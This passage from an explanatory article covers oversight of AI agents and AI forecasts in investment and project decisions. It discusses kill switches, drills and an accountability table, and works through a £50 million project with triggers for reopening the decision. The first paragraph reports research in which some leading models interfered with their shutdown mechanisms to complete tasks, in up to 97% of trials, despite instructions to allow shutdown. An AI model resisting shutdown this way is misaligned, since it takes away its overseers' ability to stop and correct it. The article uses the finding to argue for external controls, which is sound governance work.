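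Calvello wants asset owners to find out what the agents can do, who watches them, and whether the kill switch works. The chart shows none of this. The pension fund could ask whether Atlas can place an order or only draft one, whether Sentinel runs on the same AI model as Atlas, and when the person above Sentinel last overruled it. Calvello warns that his assessment framework is for this point in time and that things can change quickly. The framework is advice, but some of the risks behind it have been studied in experiments. He cites research with more than 100,000 trials, in which some leading models interfered with their shutdown mechanisms so that they could complete their work. In certain settings they did so in as many as 97% of trials, although they had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

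A fund shouldn't depend on the agent responding to a stop command. It can have its broker reject the agent's orders instead. INFORMS describes kill switches that "have never been exercised under realistic conditions" as the hardest failure to fix. A realistic drill would stop the agent halfway through a rebalancing, when the fund may have sold one set of shares without buying the other, and someone has to know how to finish the job by hand. Drills interrupt work and make the fund miss some trading opportunities, but they are the least disruptive way to discover problems such as the only person with the password being away.

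### The £50 million project with these arrangements

The AI in the £50 million project produces forecasts and can't spend money, so stopping it just means freezing the updates and going back to the approved version. The company's bigger problem was that its forecast fell from +£11.0 million to −£3.5 million over four months and nobody had the job of responding. It could divide the work like this:

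| Person | What they sign or record |
|---|---|
| Project sponsor | The business case, and her own probabilities for the three outcomes before she sees the AI's |
| Finance analyst | Which figures she traced to a source, and what she changed in the AI's scenarios |
| Head of planning, who owns the forecasting system | The model version, inputs and settings; he receives the alerts and can freeze updates or suspend new commitments |
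| Committee members | Their own estimates before the meeting, then their votes, reasons and the triggers for reopening |
| Finance director | Any large payment that the company can't recover, after confirming that no alert is unresolved |
| Internal audit | A yearly test with planted errors and a false alert |

The committee approves the project at +£11.0 million and agrees to reopen it in any of these circumstances:

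- The expected net value falls £5 million below the approved figure, to +£6.0 million or less.
- The probability of the £20 million outcome rises above 30%.
- The company is about to sign the building contract, which will make £20 million unrecoverable.

The £5 million figure has to be large enough that chance variation between runs rarely produces a fall of that size. Suppose that rerunning the model on the same information changes the net value with a standard deviation of £1.5 million. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about £2.1 million (1.5 × √2). A fall of £5 million or more would occur by chance in about 1 comparison in 100, and a fall of £3 million or more in about 8.

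The probability trigger exists because risk can change substantially with little change in net value. If the probabilities moved to 45%, 20% and 35%, the net value would be +£9.5 million, only £1.5 million below the approved figure, but the chance of losing £30 million would rise from 20% to 35%.

In month 2 the net value is +£3.8 million and the probability of the £20 million outcome is 32.5%, which triggers two alerts. The head of planning suspends new commitments and tells the committee's chair. Leaving these steps to the sponsor would be unwise, because Chang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people held accountable for outcomes became more committed to investments already made.

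By then the company has spent £1 million that it can't recover. The project's expected present value is £53.8 million and £49 million remains to be spent, so continuing is worth about £4.8 million. But both monthly revisions were downward and the same size. Revisions shouldn't be so predictable if the forecast uses its information well, so the members should ask whether the model is adjusting to bad news too slowly. If they expect two more such revisions, the present value will be £46.5 million, continuing will be worth −£2.5 million, and they should stop and accept the £1 million loss.

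Suppose finance staff explain that one revision came from the loss of a customer and the other from a rise in energy prices. The committee votes to continue and the company signs the contract. Years later the project has returned £20 million, leaving the company with a loss of £30 million. A second company with none of these arrangements makes the same investment and loses the same amount.

| What the board asks | Without the arrangements | With them |
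|---|---|---|
| What did the committee approve? | The file shows its approval beside a forecast of −£3.5 million | A forecast of +£11.0 million, with a one in five chance of this loss |
| Who knew that the case had weakened? | The sponsor saw the updates, but had no duty to report them | The head of planning told the chair in month 2 |
| Why did the company sign the contract? | It was next on the schedule | The committee valued continuing at £4.8 million and accepted finance's explanation |
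| Who might deserve blame? | Probably the sponsor, because her name is on the file | The members, if they didn't test the explanation; possibly nobody, if they did |

The records could also count against someone. If the head of planning had received the alert but said nothing until after the company signed the contract, the board could use the records to show that he knew, had a duty to speak, and had the power to suspend the signing. He would deserve some of the blame and couldn't reasonably call himself a scapegoat.
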